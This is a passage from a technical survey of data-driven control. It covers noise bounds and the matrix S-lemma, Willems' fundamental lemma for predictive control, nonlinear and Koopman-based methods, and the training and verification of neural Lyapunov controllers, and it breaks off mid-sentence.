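With noise, the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, and the recording satisfies X⁺ = AX + BU + W, where W holds the unknown noise samples. Without some limit on W, every plant fits every recording. The engineer therefore has to supply a bound. Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, use a general quadratic bound whose simplest form is

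WWᵀ ≼ Φ

for a known matrix Φ. This limits the total squared noise over the recording in every direction of the state space. It requires no assumption about the noise's probability distribution.

Because W = X⁺ − AX − BU, the consistent plants are exactly those with

(X⁺ − AX − BU)(X⁺ − AX − BU)ᵀ ≼ Φ.

*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), a review of this line of work, describes the resulting design problem as robust control. The recorded data and the noise bound determine the set of plants.

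Suppose the noise in the one-sample example is at most ε in size. The plants consistent with the data are those with a − b between 0.2 − ε and 0.2 + ε. Under K = −1, a − b is also the closed-loop factor, so the loop is provably stable for any ε below 0.8. At ε = 0.8, the closed loop could be x⁺ = x, which doesn't converge to zero.

If the assumed noise bound is too small, the proof may be wrong. An engineer who assumes ε = 0.5 will conclude that K = −1 is safe, but if the noise was actually −1, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x, which is unstable.

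### The matrix S-lemma

With more states, nobody can check the consistent plants by listing them. But the noise bound is a quadratic inequality in A and B, and so is the Lyapunov condition

P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ ≻ 0.

The engineer needs to know whether every A and B that satisfy the first inequality also satisfy the second.

Vladimir Yakubovich's *S-lemma* answers this kind of question for ordinary quadratic functions f and g of a vector. Suppose g is positive somewhere. Then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0 exactly when there is a number α ≥ 0 such that f − αg ≥ 0 everywhere. One direction is easy, since f − αg ≥ 0 gives f ≥ αg ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0. The other direction is surprising because a single α is always enough, even if neither function is convex. Finding α means solving a linear matrix inequality.

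The one-sample example shows how this works. Write c for a − b and take ε = 0.5. The consistent plants have g = 0.25 − (c − 0.2)² ≥ 0, and K = −1 is stabilising if f = 1 − c² > 0. With α = 2,

f − 2g = (c − 0.4)² + 0.42,

which is always at least 0.42. So f is at least 0.42 for every consistent plant, and the proof is complete. A suitable α exists for every ε below 0.8 and for none above it, so this method finds the true limit.

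The usual S-lemma doesn't cover matrix inequalities like the two above, so Van Waarde and colleagues extended it to quadratic functions of a matrix. Their extension includes the case where the Lyapunov inequality is strict and the noise inequality isn't. They then treated KP as a single unknown and took a Schur complement, as in the model-based design, to get one linear matrix inequality in P, KP, α and one further positive number. If it has a solution, the resulting K stabilises every consistent plant.

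In the formulation based on the S-lemma, the number of unknowns doesn't depend on the length of the recording, whereas in the De Persis–Tesi formula the unknown matrix Θ has a row for every sample. For a simulated fighter aircraft with six states, two inputs and 750 samples, a formulation like De Persis–Tesi would have at least 4,500 unknowns. The S-lemma formulation has 56, even with a performance target included.

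### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Van Waarde and colleagues describe their condition as necessary and sufficient. If the inequality has no solution, then no gain K and matrix P together satisfy the Lyapunov condition for every consistent plant. This is stronger than earlier results, which were only sufficient. They demonstrate the difference on the plant x⁺ = x + u + w, with three samples and w = 0.5 each time:

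U = [−0.5  0.5  −1.5],  X = [0  0  1],  X⁺ = [0  1  0].

The engineer knows only that the squared noise values add up to at most 1. Two earlier methods, including De Persis and Tesi's method for noisy data, find no controller here. The new inequality gives K = −1.5, which can be checked by hand. The noise in the first two samples must have been b/2 and 1 − b/2, whose squares add up to at least 0.5. The square of the third noise value, 1.5b − a, is therefore at most 0.5. The closed-loop factor, a − 1.5b, has the same magnitude, so its magnitude is at most 0.71 for every plant consistent with the data. One such plant has a = b = 0, so the data don't even show that the input has an effect.

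However, the inequality is necessary only for this type of noise bound and for a single P shared by all plants. Necessity also requires a *Slater condition*, meaning that the noise bound leaves some slack. One can check this condition from the data, and it held in all 600 datasets in the paper's stabilisation experiment. If it fails, a solution of the inequality still proves stability.

Engineers more often know a limit on the noise in each sample, such as ‖w‖² ≤ ε, than a limit on the total. Adding this up over T samples gives the valid but looser bound WWᵀ ≼ TεI. For example, with 100 samples of a one-state plant and |w| ≤ 0.1, the sum of squares is at most 1, so the looser bound also allows a single disturbance of size 1 with no noise in the other 99 samples. A gain might therefore stabilise every plant that fits the per-sample limits but fail for one that fits only the looser bound.

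In the stabilisation experiment, van Waarde and colleagues used an unstable plant with three states and two inputs, and 100 datasets of 20 samples each at every noise level. They knew the limit ε on ‖w‖² and used the looser bound.

| ε | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a stabilising gain | 100% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 73% |

More noise makes the set of consistent plants larger, so a single gain is less likely to work for all of them. The experiment doesn't separate this cause of failure from the loose noise bound or the need for a single P.

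The controller in the aircraft simulation was meant to keep random noise from affecting a chosen output, as measured by the squared H₂ norm. The best value with a perfect model is 1.000. The controller computed from 750 samples achieved 1.007 with a noise standard deviation of 0.005, 1.146 at 0.05 and 3.579 at 0.5. At 1, the inequality had no solution. With fewer than 500 samples, every controller was stabilising, but performance was often poor.

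The assumed bound also had a large effect. At a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing the bound by about 10% improved the result from 3.579 to 2.706 with the same method. Van Waarde and colleagues could confirm that both bounds were valid because they had generated the noise themselves, but an engineer with a real plant can't check a bound this way.

### New noise models

Huang, Camlibel and van Waarde (2026), in *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control*, reduce the mismatch between these noise bounds and what engineers know by bounding the total squared noise over all states together. The older bound WWᵀ ≼ TεI limits each direction separately, so with three states it allows three times as much total squared noise as the per-sample limits do.

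The improvement comes from the residuals of a least-squares fit of A and B, which no linear model can explain and which must therefore be noise. Suppose the noise is spread evenly through the ball ‖w‖² ≤ ε in three dimensions. Over a long recording, the squared residuals in each direction add up to about a fifth of Tε. The old bound then leaves four fifths of Tε in each direction for errors in A and B. The new bound counts the residuals in all three directions against a single total of Tε, which leaves only two fifths. The controller therefore has to handle a smaller set of plants.

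Huang and colleagues prove another version of the S-lemma for this bound, and their inequality is again necessary and sufficient for a common P. Whenever the old inequality has a solution, so does the new one. They tested a related method for proving from data that an electrical circuit is passive, meaning that it can't release more energy than it has received. Across 20 combinations of noise level and recording length, the method succeeded on 2 to 12 percentage points more datasets with the new bound than with the old one. The gain is modest, but the new inequality is no harder to solve.

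When each sample has its own limit, there is reportedly still no tractable condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A designer can use a separate multiplier α for each sample, which gives a valid proof and is less conservative than the old bound, but the number of unknowns then grows with the length of the recording.

Sensor errors are a different problem, because the plant's dynamics multiply them. In the one-sample example, suppose the reading x = 1 was too high by 0.001. The true state was then 0.999, and the consistent plants satisfy 0.999a − b = 0.2. One of them has a = 10,000, and its closed loop under K = −1 is x⁺ = 10.2x, which is unstable. An engineer might rule out such a plant on other grounds, but not from the recording. The same problem arises with every other linear gain, however small the sensor error.

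The two-sample recording does much better. Even if every state reading is wrong by up to 0.05, the closed-loop factor under K = −0.7 is between 0.41 and 0.60. So with imperfect sensors, an engineer again needs data that nearly identify the plant. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (2025) extends the informativity approach from disturbances to more general errors in the recorded data.

### Continuous time

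Most machines move in continuous time, where a linear plant has the form ẋ = Ax + Bu. De Persis and Tesi give a version of their formula for this case, but it needs samples of ẋ in place of X⁺, and sensors rarely measure the state's rate of change. Estimating ẋ from noisy state measurements amplifies the noise.

Wakaiki (2026), in *Operator-Based Data Embedding for Data-Driven Control*, avoids the derivative by using integrals. Multiply the plant equation by a smooth function φ(t) that is zero at the start and end of the recording, then integrate. Integration by parts moves the derivative from x to φ:

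−∫φ′x dt = A∫φx dt + B∫φu dt.

The engineer chooses φ and so knows φ′ exactly. Suppose ẋ = ax with a unknown, and the engineer records x = eᵗ for one second, starting at t = 0. With φ = t(1 − t), the integrals −∫φ′x dt and ∫φx dt both equal 3 − e, or about 0.28, so a = 1.

Wakaiki's method uses all such functions φ at once, but the result still reduces to matrices of fixed size. The noise model covers disturbances, sensor errors and input errors. Under a condition on the noise bound, Wakaiki derives linear matrix inequalities that are necessary and sufficient for stabilisation with a common P. If the engineer has only samples, the method reconstructs the signal between them and treats the reconstruction error, which the paper bounds, as extra sensor noise.

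*Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time Systems with Noisy Input-Output Data* (Wakaiki, 2026) deals with plants whose full state the engineer can't measure. The engineer must know the plant's order and a bound on the noise. The method can use several short recordings instead of one long one, which helps when the plant is unstable. In discrete time, a deviation of 1 in the example plant grows to 38 over 20 uncontrolled steps, but it never exceeds 2.5 in four separate runs of five steps.

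### One Lyapunov function for every plant

All of these noisy-data methods require a single Lyapunov function that works for every consistent plant. Without noise, this requirement rules out no gain that stabilises every consistent plant, because such a gain gives them all the same closed loop. It also rules out none for plants with one state, since V = x² decreases for every stable linear loop. With noise and two or more states, a gain may stabilise every consistent plant even when no common Lyapunov function exists.

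Suppose the plant is

x₁⁺ = x₂,  x₂⁺ = cx₂ + u,

and the recording determines everything except c, which could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The controller u = −0.8x₁ stabilises all of these plants, because its loop is stable for any constant c with |c| < 1.8. But no linear gain has a Lyapunov function that works for all of them.

A common Lyapunov function would fall at every step even if c changed from one step to the next. But if c switches between 1.5 and −1.5 so that cx₂ and u always have the same sign, then |x₂⁺| = 1.5|x₂| + |u|, and x₂ grows whatever the controller does. No common Lyapunov function can therefore exist, and a design method that requires one will find no solution. For this plant, such methods work only if |c| is known to be below 1. With a separate Lyapunov function for each value of c, stabilizing gains exist for any known limit on |c| below 2.

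Van Waarde and colleagues left Lyapunov functions that depend on the plant to future work. Such functions are harder to search for, because the S-lemma argument above needs the same P in the inequality for every A and B. If the inequality has no solution, an engineer can instead collect more data or excite the plant more strongly, which usually makes the consistent set smaller. In the example, a smaller set means a narrower range of c.

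The stricter requirement does give a stronger guarantee. *An adaptive extension to robust data-driven predictive control under parametric uncertainty* (2025) proves that a common Lyapunov function keeps the closed loop stable even if A and B change at every step, as long as they stay within the consistent set. This is useful for a plant whose parameters drift with temperature or wear. If c really could jump between −1.5 and 1.5, no linear gain would guarantee stability, so the correct output of the design method would be no controller.

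## Direct design for predictive control and nonlinear plants

The direct methods of the last section compute one fixed linear gain. That gain doesn't account for actuator limits, and on a nonlinear plant it may fail far from the target. Predictive control handles limits by planning ahead, and it can compute those plans from recorded data instead of a model. Nonlinear plants are harder, because the data alone don't show how the plant behaves in states the recording didn't cover.

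### Willems' fundamental lemma

Jan Willems and colleagues published the key result in 2005. Take a linear plant with n states, m inputs and a measured output y, and cut a recording of it into all its overlapping windows of L steps. Each window lists L inputs and L outputs. The *fundamental lemma* assumes noise-free data, a controllable plant and a recorded input that is persistently exciting of order L + n. Then a sequence of L inputs ū and L outputs ȳ is a possible trajectory of the plant exactly when it is a weighted sum of the recorded windows:

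[H(u); H(y)]α = [ū; ȳ] for some vector of weights α.

Here H(u) and H(y) are *Hankel matrices*, whose columns are the successive windows of the recorded inputs and outputs.

Because the plant is linear, any weighted sum of trajectories is also a trajectory. For every L-step trajectory to be a weighted sum of the recorded windows, the windows must span a space of dimension mL + n, because a trajectory has mL freely chosen input values and n values for the starting state. Schoellig and colleagues note that this rank condition is necessary and sufficient for windows longer than a minimum set by the plant, and it doesn't require controllability.

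Suppose the example plant starts at 1 and the engineer applies the inputs 0, −1, 0 and 0. The outputs are 1, 1.2, 0.44 and 0.528, which gives three two-step windows:

| Window | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −1 | 1, 1.2 |
| B | −1, 0 | 1.2, 0.44 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0.44, 0.528 |

Their rank is 3, which equals mL + n, so their linear combinations give every two-step trajectory. Adding 0.7 times window B to 0.364 times window C predicts the effect of u = −0.7 at x = 1. The sum has inputs −0.7 and 0 and outputs 1 and 0.5, so the predicted next state is 0.5, which is correct.

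### Planning with recorded data

*Data-driven predictive control* replaces the model in ordinary predictive control with this equation. At every step, the optimiser searches for weights α whose combined window begins with the plant's most recent inputs and outputs. The rest of the window is the plan. Among the plans that respect the limits, the optimiser picks the one that minimises the objective function. The controller applies the first input of that plan, then plans again.

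The window must include recent inputs and outputs because the current output alone may not determine the state. With a one-step actuator delay, the example plant's output would go from 1 to 1.2 if the last input was 0, and to 0.2 if it was −1. Matching the last few inputs and outputs removes this ambiguity, so the method needs no separate state estimator.

With T past steps and L planned steps, the lemma requires at least

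(m + 1)(L + T + n) − 1

samples. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation with a car that has to drive to a target position and measures only its position. The car has two states and one input. With L = 20 and T = 4, the bound is 2 × 26 − 1 = 51 samples. On flat ground, where the car's dynamics are linear, the planning problem had no solution with far fewer samples. From 51 samples on, the car behaved exactly as it did under predictive control with the exact model, and more data brought no improvement.

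On bumpy ground with sensor noise, the controller needed more data to stabilise the car, and a nonzero error remained. With well-tuned penalty terms, its performance approached that of predictive control with a model that wrongly assumed flat ground. The controller used the standard algorithm, without extensions for nonlinear plants. The recorded data did not compensate for the false assumption of linearity, and a linear model would not have done so either.

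### Restoring the stability proof

The basic direct predictive control scheme has no stability proof, even with perfect data. As with a known model, planning a few steps ahead doesn't by itself guarantee stability. The usual remedy is to add a terminal cost and a terminal set, but engineers normally compute both from a model.

*Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (Berberich, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) requires the last n inputs and outputs of every plan to equal their target values, a condition that needs no model. One step at the target would not be enough because, with the delayed actuator, the output can be zero before an earlier input has taken effect.

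For the proof, put the target at zero. As in the model-based proof, the controller can always continue the old plan, here with one more step at rest, so the optimal cost J falls by at least yᵀQy + uᵀRu at every step. This doesn't yet make J a Lyapunov function, because the input and output can both be zero for a moment while the state is not. Since the outputs eventually reveal the state, however, there is a positive definite quadratic function W with

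W(x⁺) − W(x) ≤ −½‖x‖² + c₁‖u‖² + c₂‖y‖².

For a small enough γ > 0, the fall in J outweighs γ times the two positive terms. The sum V = J + γW then falls by at least ½γ‖x‖² at every step, and the state converges exponentially to the target. The engineer does not have to compute W, because the proof relies only on its existence.

The theorem requires an input that is persistently exciting of a somewhat higher order, L + 2n, but the engineer needs only an upper bound on n. The theorem covers every starting state from which some admissible plan reaches the target exactly. For the example plant with |u| ≤ 1 and five steps to reach the target, these are the states with |x| ≤ 2.99. The model-based design, which used a terminal set, covered |x| ≤ 3.50 with the same number of steps.

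Berberich and Allgöwer (2024), in *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*, describe several ways to enlarge this region. One way is to compute a terminal cost and set from data, though the known method works only for some plants, such as those with a single output and an exactly known order. A long enough horizon also gives stability without a terminal condition.

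A third option lets the optimiser choose the steady state at which the plan ends and penalises its distance from the desired one. This also means the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which input holds the plant at the desired state. In the example, holding the plant at x = 1 takes a constant input of −0.2, which can't be calculated without knowing a and b.

### Noisy data and convergence near the target

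Sensor noise corrupts both the recent measurements from which the plan starts and the recorded windows, and the weights α multiply the errors in those windows. If each reading is off by at most 0.01, the weights 0.7 and 0.364 add an error of at most about 0.011 to a predicted output. Weights of 100 and −100 could add an error of 2.

Berberich and colleagues therefore made three changes. They added a slack variable σ to the predicted outputs, so that the equations still have a solution when the data are inconsistent. They added the penalties λ₁ε‖α‖² + λ₂‖σ‖² to the cost, where ε is the noise bound, to keep the weights and the slack small. Their controller also applies n inputs from each plan before planning again, because with noise the old plan no longer takes the plant exactly to the target, and the new plan needs n steps to correct the difference.

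The guarantee is now weaker. For any sublevel set of V chosen as the set of starting states, V converges exponentially to a small value that depends on ε, provided the noise is small enough, the recorded input is exciting enough compared with the noise, and the penalties lie in a suitable range. The state ends up near the target but need not converge to it, a property called *practical* stability. Some weakening is unavoidable because a controller that acts on noisy readings keeps disturbing the plant. Less noise or stronger excitation brings the final state closer to the target and enlarges the region of attraction.

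The noise limit depends on constants of the unknown plant, and Berberich and colleagues describe their theorem as qualitative. An engineer can use it to decide which way to adjust the design, but unlike the linear matrix inequality of the last section, it doesn't produce a certificate for a particular machine.

They tested the scheme on a simulated system of four water tanks. The recording had 400 samples with errors of up to 0.002, and the horizon was 30 steps. With the terminal condition, the water levels settled close to their targets. Without it, the same settings made the loop diverge, even though the tanks are stable without control, but a higher penalty on the inputs stabilised the loop. When the penalty on α was too low, the loop became unstable even with the terminal condition. Assuming 10 states instead of the true 4 caused no problems, but assuming fewer than 4 could destabilise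 the loop.

### What replaces linearity

For the tank with the cubic term, x⁺ = 1.2x + x³ + u, the sum of two trajectories is generally not a trajectory, so the fundamental lemma fails. Direct methods for nonlinear plants use other prior knowledge in place of linearity.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Lyapunov function | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearise around the target | a bound on the nonlinear remainder | quadratic in the state | local |
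| Cancel the nonlinear terms | a list of all functions in the dynamics | quadratic in the state | global if the cancellation is exact |
| Use state-dependent matrices | a list of all functions in the dynamics | quadratic in the state | local, with a computed radius |
| Use a Koopman model | functions of the state that evolve almost linearly | quadratic in those functions | local |

### Linearising around the target

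The simplest method is to treat the nonlinear terms as noise and apply the linear design for noisy data. Suppose the engineer starts the tank at x = 0.2 and applies u = −0.2. The next state is 0.048, of which 0.008 comes from the cubic term. If the engineer knows that the remainder at this point is at most 0.008 in magnitude, the linear coefficients satisfy 0.2 ≤ a − b ≤ 0.28. The controller u = −x therefore stabilises the linear part, and the tank is stable for small enough deviations.

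How small depends on the remainder at other states, which this recording doesn't show. If the engineer also knows that the remainder never exceeds |x|³, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.28 + x²)|x|, and V = x² falls as long as |x| < 0.85. The true region of attraction under this controller is only slightly larger, at |x| < 0.89. But almost all of the certified region comes from the assumed bound rather than the data. Li, Huang and Zhao (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation*, criticise the existing version of this method for making restrictive assumptions about the remainder and not estimating the region of attraction.

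Predictive control can linearise the plant again as its state changes. Berberich and Allgöwer describe a scheme that plans using only the most recent measurements, which approximately follow the linearisation at the current state. The plant must be smooth, its input must enter linearly, and the controller must move it slowly enough for the approximation to hold. The guaranteed region of attraction is a neighbourhood of all the plant's steady states, not just of the target. A car, for example, could start from any position as long as it doesn't drive too fast. As before, the controller is guaranteed to bring the plant near the target.

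This scheme has worked in experiments on a real four-tank system and a soft robot. But its data must stay persistently exciting while the controller brings the plant to rest, a conflict that also arises in adaptive control. Engineers can add a small test signal or stop updating the data near the target, but Berberich and Allgöwer consider a rigorous solution an open problem.

### Using a library of known functions

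Engineers often know which functions appear in the dynamics, but not their coefficients. If they know that the tank's next state is a combination of x, x³ and u, three suitable noise-free samples are enough to determine its behaviour everywhere. The controller u = −0.7x − x³ then cancels the cubic term and gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x, for which V = x² proves stability from every starting state. For polynomial plants, data-driven methods based on sum-of-squares programming can also give global guarantees, although Li and colleagues note that these methods often scale poorly.

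Small modeling errors can destroy the global guarantee. If noise makes the estimated cubic coefficient 5% too low, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05x³, which diverges whenever |x| starts above about 3.2. If instead the plant has an extra term 0.1x⁵ that is missing from the library, the loop diverges whenever |x| starts above about 1.5. At x = 0.2 this term is only 0.00003, so data recorded near the target would not reveal it.

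Libraries of known functions also work for predictive control. If a linear plant has a nonlinear actuator, the engineer can treat each known function of the input as a separate input, and the fundamental lemma applies again. The planning problem is then usually nonconvex, so the solver may not find the best plan. Berberich and Allgöwer also point out that it is hard to verify that a real plant belongs to the assumed class.

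### State-dependent representations

Li and colleagues use a library of known functions without cancelling any nonlinear terms. They write the plant as x⁺ = A(x)x + B(x)u, where the entries of A and B are combinations of these functions with unknown coefficients. For the tank, A(x) = a₀ + a₁x² and B = b. Their design has three steps.

1. Choose a radius r and bound the known functions for ‖x‖ ≤ r. Here x² lies between 0 and r².
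2. Use the recording and a noise bound to find the set of possible coefficients.
3. Look for a gain K and a matrix P that satisfy the Lyapunov inequality at every corner of the resulting set of matrices, for all possible coefficients. Since the matrices enter the inequality linearly after the usual reformulation, it then holds everywhere in between.

V = xᵀPx now falls throughout the ball of radius r, but a trajectory could still leave the ball while V falls. The certified region is therefore a smaller ball, with radius

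r₀ = r·√(λmin(P)/(λmax(P) − ε)), or r if that is smaller.

Here λmin(P) and λmax(P) are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, and V falls by at least ε‖x‖² per step. For V = x₁² + 16x₂² from the first section, r₀ is only about a quarter of r, but with one state r₀ is no smaller than r.

For the tank, suppose the recording determines a₀, a₁ and b to within 0.1, so that a₀ is between 1.1 and 1.3 and the other two are between 0.9 and 1.1. With K = −1.9, the factor a₀ + a₁x² − 1.9b lies between −0.99 and −0.41 + 1.1x². Its magnitude is therefore certain to stay below 1 for |x| < 1.13, which is the certified region. The true region for this gain is |x| < 1.30. With K = −0.7, the same test certifies only |x| < 0.55. The larger gain makes the loop overshoot near the target, but it lets the loop tolerate a larger cubic term farther out.

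The number of corners can be a problem. With four states and one input, there may be 2²⁰, or about a million, if every entry of A and B varies. Constant entries add no corners, and in practice many entries are constant. Li and colleagues also extend the method to disturbances and limited inputs.

### Koopman models with error bounds

Some nonlinear plants become linear if the engineer adds functions of the state to the list of states. Consider

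x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁,  x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + x₁² + u.

Adding z = x₁² as a third state gives z⁺ = 0.25z and x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + z + u, so the plant is linear in (x₁, x₂, z). This is the idea behind the *Koopman operator*, which describes how functions of the state evolve. The evolution is always linear but usually involves infinitely many functions. For the tank, the next value of x³ contains x⁹, whose next value contains x²⁷, and so on.

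In practice, engineers pick a finite list of functions and fit their evolution by least squares, a method called *extended dynamic mode decomposition* (EDMD). Because the fit has an error, a controller that stabilises the fitted model may not stabilise the plant. In *SafEDMD*, Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024) derived error bounds that shrink to zero at the target, which allow a stronger guarantee than fixed bounds do. With a fixed bound |e| ≤ 0.1, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e is certain only to end up within 0.2 of the target, as in the first section. If instead |e| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.6|x|, and the state converges to the target.

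Their fitted model is *bilinear*, meaning that it includes products of the input and the chosen functions, because the effect of an input on x³, for example, depends on x. A semidefinite program then finds a controller that stabilises the model for every error within the bounds, and therefore stabilises the plant. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) describes SafEDMD as the first Koopman-based method with rigorous guarantees from data to closed loop. It extends the method to performance guarantees, such as a limit on how much the loop amplifies disturbances.

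The Lyapunov function is quadratic in the chosen functions, so its sublevel sets can have more varied shapes than the ellipsoids of xᵀPx. The engineer doesn't need to know exactly which functions appear in the dynamics, but Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice of functions can limit the stability guarantee on strongly nonlinear or high-dimensional plants.

### Plants that vary with a known signal

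*Linear parameter-varying* plants, x⁺ = A(p)x + B(p)u, fall between linear and nonlinear plants. Their matrices depend on a measured signal p, such as airspeed for an aircraft whose response changes with it. Wang and Angeli (2026) prove stability for predictive control of such plants when the recorded data are noisy.

Wang and Angeli's main technique is to require the weights α to be nonnegative and add up to a fixed number, so the noise in a prediction can't grow without limit. The controller can then tighten its limits by a margin computed in advance. But the restriction may rule out some plans the controller needs, so before operation they check that the recorded windows, scaled up by that fixed number, cover every plan that could follow from an earlier one.

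With this check, they prove that the controller always has a valid plan, that the plant stays within its limits, and that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the noise. They use the optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. The guarantee holds for every starting state that has a valid first plan, whatever the initial sensor error.

The controller needs the values of p over the whole planning horizon. The tank fits the required form with p = x², but future values of x² depend on the plan itself, so the theorem doesn't cover the tank. The method suits plants whose p follows a known schedule.

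Wang and Angeli simulated an unstable oscillator whose stiffness follows such a schedule, with sensor errors of up to 0.001. The oscillator started at a displacement of −0.7, settled close to the target and stayed within its limits of 1 for displacement, 2 for velocity and 4 for the input. However, to keep the sum of the weights down to about 3.7, they let the oscillator move up to four times beyond these limits while recording the data, which many real machines could not do safely.

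The scheme also involves identification. It plans with recorded windows, but it computes its backup gain and safety margins from a set of possible plant matrices built around a least-squares estimate.

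## The case for learning a Lyapunov function with the controller

The direct methods above mostly use a linear gain or another controller of fixed form, with a Lyapunov function that is quadratic in the state or in functions the engineer chose. These choices keep the search convex, but a plant may need a different kind of controller, and a quadratic function may certify only a small part of the true region of attraction. A neural network can approximate any continuous function, so researchers now train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function. This search is not convex, and training tests the stability conditions only at sampled states. A separate program, the *verifier*, must prove that the conditions hold at all the states in between.

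Most of this work assumes a known model. Its training data are states at which a computer evaluates the plant's equations, not recordings from a physical machine.

### The training loop

Let the plant be x⁺ = f(x, u), the controller network π, and the candidate Lyapunov function V. The engineer chooses a region around the target, then repeats three steps.

1. Train π and V on a set of sampled states, using a loss that penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions.
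2. Run the verifier, which looks for a *counterexample*, a state in the region where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again. If it proves that none exists, stop.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use this loss at each sampled state x:

β·max(0, ρ·min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)) + max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ).

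The first term is positive when V is too small, and the second is positive when V does not fall by at least δ in one step. β, ρ, κ and δ are settings. V(0) = 0 needs no penalty because the network subtracts its output at the target.

The tank with the cubic term, x⁺ = 1.2x + x³ + u, shows how the loop works. In this example, V is fixed at x², the controller is u = −kx, and the goal is to certify |x| ≤ 1 with δ = 0.01. Suppose the first samples are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 0.7 the loss is zero, but the verifier returns x = 0.9, where V rises from 0.81 to 1.39. Training with this extra sample might give k = 1.1. The loss is zero again, but the verifier returns x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.21. The next round might give k = 1.5. The closed loop is then x⁺ = (x² − 0.3)x, and V falls everywhere in the region except at the target, so no counterexamples remain.

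With real networks, joint training from random weights often fails to converge. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate LQR, then fit V to that controller, and only then train both together. Before running the verifier, they also search for counterexamples by starting from random states and moving each one in the direction that increases the violation. This takes little compute and quickly finds many bad states, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

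Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced the loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) for continuous-time plants with known dynamics. Dai and colleagues' *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) applied it to discrete-time plants modeled by neural networks. Yang and colleagues (2024) used faster verifiers that propagate bounds through the network layer by layer.

### From samples to a proof

A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the samples. For a plant with three states, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, began training with 15,000 of them. Spread evenly, that is about 25 per axis, and V could rise anywhere in the gaps. (Lipschitz constants can help to close the gaps, as in the Gaussian-process method above, but someone has to supply them.)

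Verifiers check whole boxes of states at once. For the tank with k = 1.5, the next state is x³ − 0.3x. When x is between 0.5 and 1, x³ is between 0.125 and 1, and −0.3x is between −0.3 and −0.15. The next state is therefore between −0.175 and 0.85, so V is at most 0.7225 after the step, and it was at least 0.25 before. These bounds don't prove that V falls, because the calculation allows x³ and −0.3x to take their largest values at different states.

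Splitting the interval solves this problem. From 0.5 to 0.75, V is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.07 after it, which proves that V decreases on that half. The other half needs one more split, so the original interval is covered by three shorter ones, each with its own proof. Once every box has passed, the decrease condition holds at all of the infinitely many states in the boxes, and the proof doesn't depend on how the engineer found π and V.

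If some boxes never pass, the controller may still be stabilising. The bounds may be too loose, or the check may have run out of time.

The certified region must still be a sublevel set of V that lies inside the verified region. In discrete time, the state could also jump out of the verified region in one step, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli compute the smallest value of V over all the outside states it could jump to. Any sublevel set below that value is safe, because jumping out would increase V, and V can only fall.

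### Very close to the target

The splitting argument fails at the target because V and its change are both zero there. For the tank, the interval from 0 to 0.1 gives an upper bound of 0.0009 on the change in V. Halving the interval lowers the bound to about 0.0002, but no interval that includes the target can have a negative bound. Verifiers therefore leave out a small ball around the target.

V guarantees that trajectories reach this ball, but not how they behave inside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that such a check can give practical stability under extra conditions, but not asymptotic stability. This limitation matters less under a persistent disturbance.

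Hu and colleagues try to close the gap with a second Lyapunov function. In continuous time, they linearise the closed loop at the target and solve a semidefinite program for a matrix P, so that zᵀPz falls along the linearised trajectories. (Here z is the state, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.) On the true closed loop,

d(zᵀPz)/dt ≤ −(q − K‖z‖)‖z‖²,

where q measures how fast the function falls in the linearisation and K bounds the effect of curvature. The function therefore falls as long as ‖z‖ < q/K. The excluded ball must fit inside a sublevel set of zᵀPz within that distance, so its radius must be below

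(q/K)·√(λmin(P)/λmax(P)).

For a magnetic levitation system, they excluded a ball of radius 0.04, and the limit was 0.062.

However, they estimate K by computing the curvature at many sampled states and taking the largest value. Like a low training loss, this estimate doesn't rule out worse values at states that weren't sampled. If the true K were more than about 1.5 times the estimate, the levitation proof would fail. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, while the argument needs the bound on a somewhat larger set. A verified bound on the curvature over that larger set would fix both problems.

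### SMT solving, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers look for values that satisfy a logical formula. The engineer asks for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions, and if the solver proves that none exists, the conditions hold. The usual choice is dReal, which uses interval arithmetic and splitting, much as in the tank example. It accepts sines, hyperbolic tangents and other nonlinear functions, so it can handle the plant's equations directly. The region must be bounded, and dReal stops splitting once boxes are smaller than a set tolerance. If a box that small still hasn't passed, it counts as a possible violation, so Hu and colleagues sample states around it and keep only those that violate a condition.

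Intervals get looser as they pass through more layers, so dReal's running time rises steeply with the depth of the network. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, used dReal to check only that V was positive for a two-state pendulum. This took 0.06 seconds for a network with two layers, 55 seconds for three and more than an hour for four.

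*Mixed-integer programming* suits networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, s) for an input s. Suppose that s lies between −l and h in the box being checked. The output z then satisfies

s = z − r,  0 ≤ z ≤ h·a,  0 ≤ r ≤ l·(1 − a),

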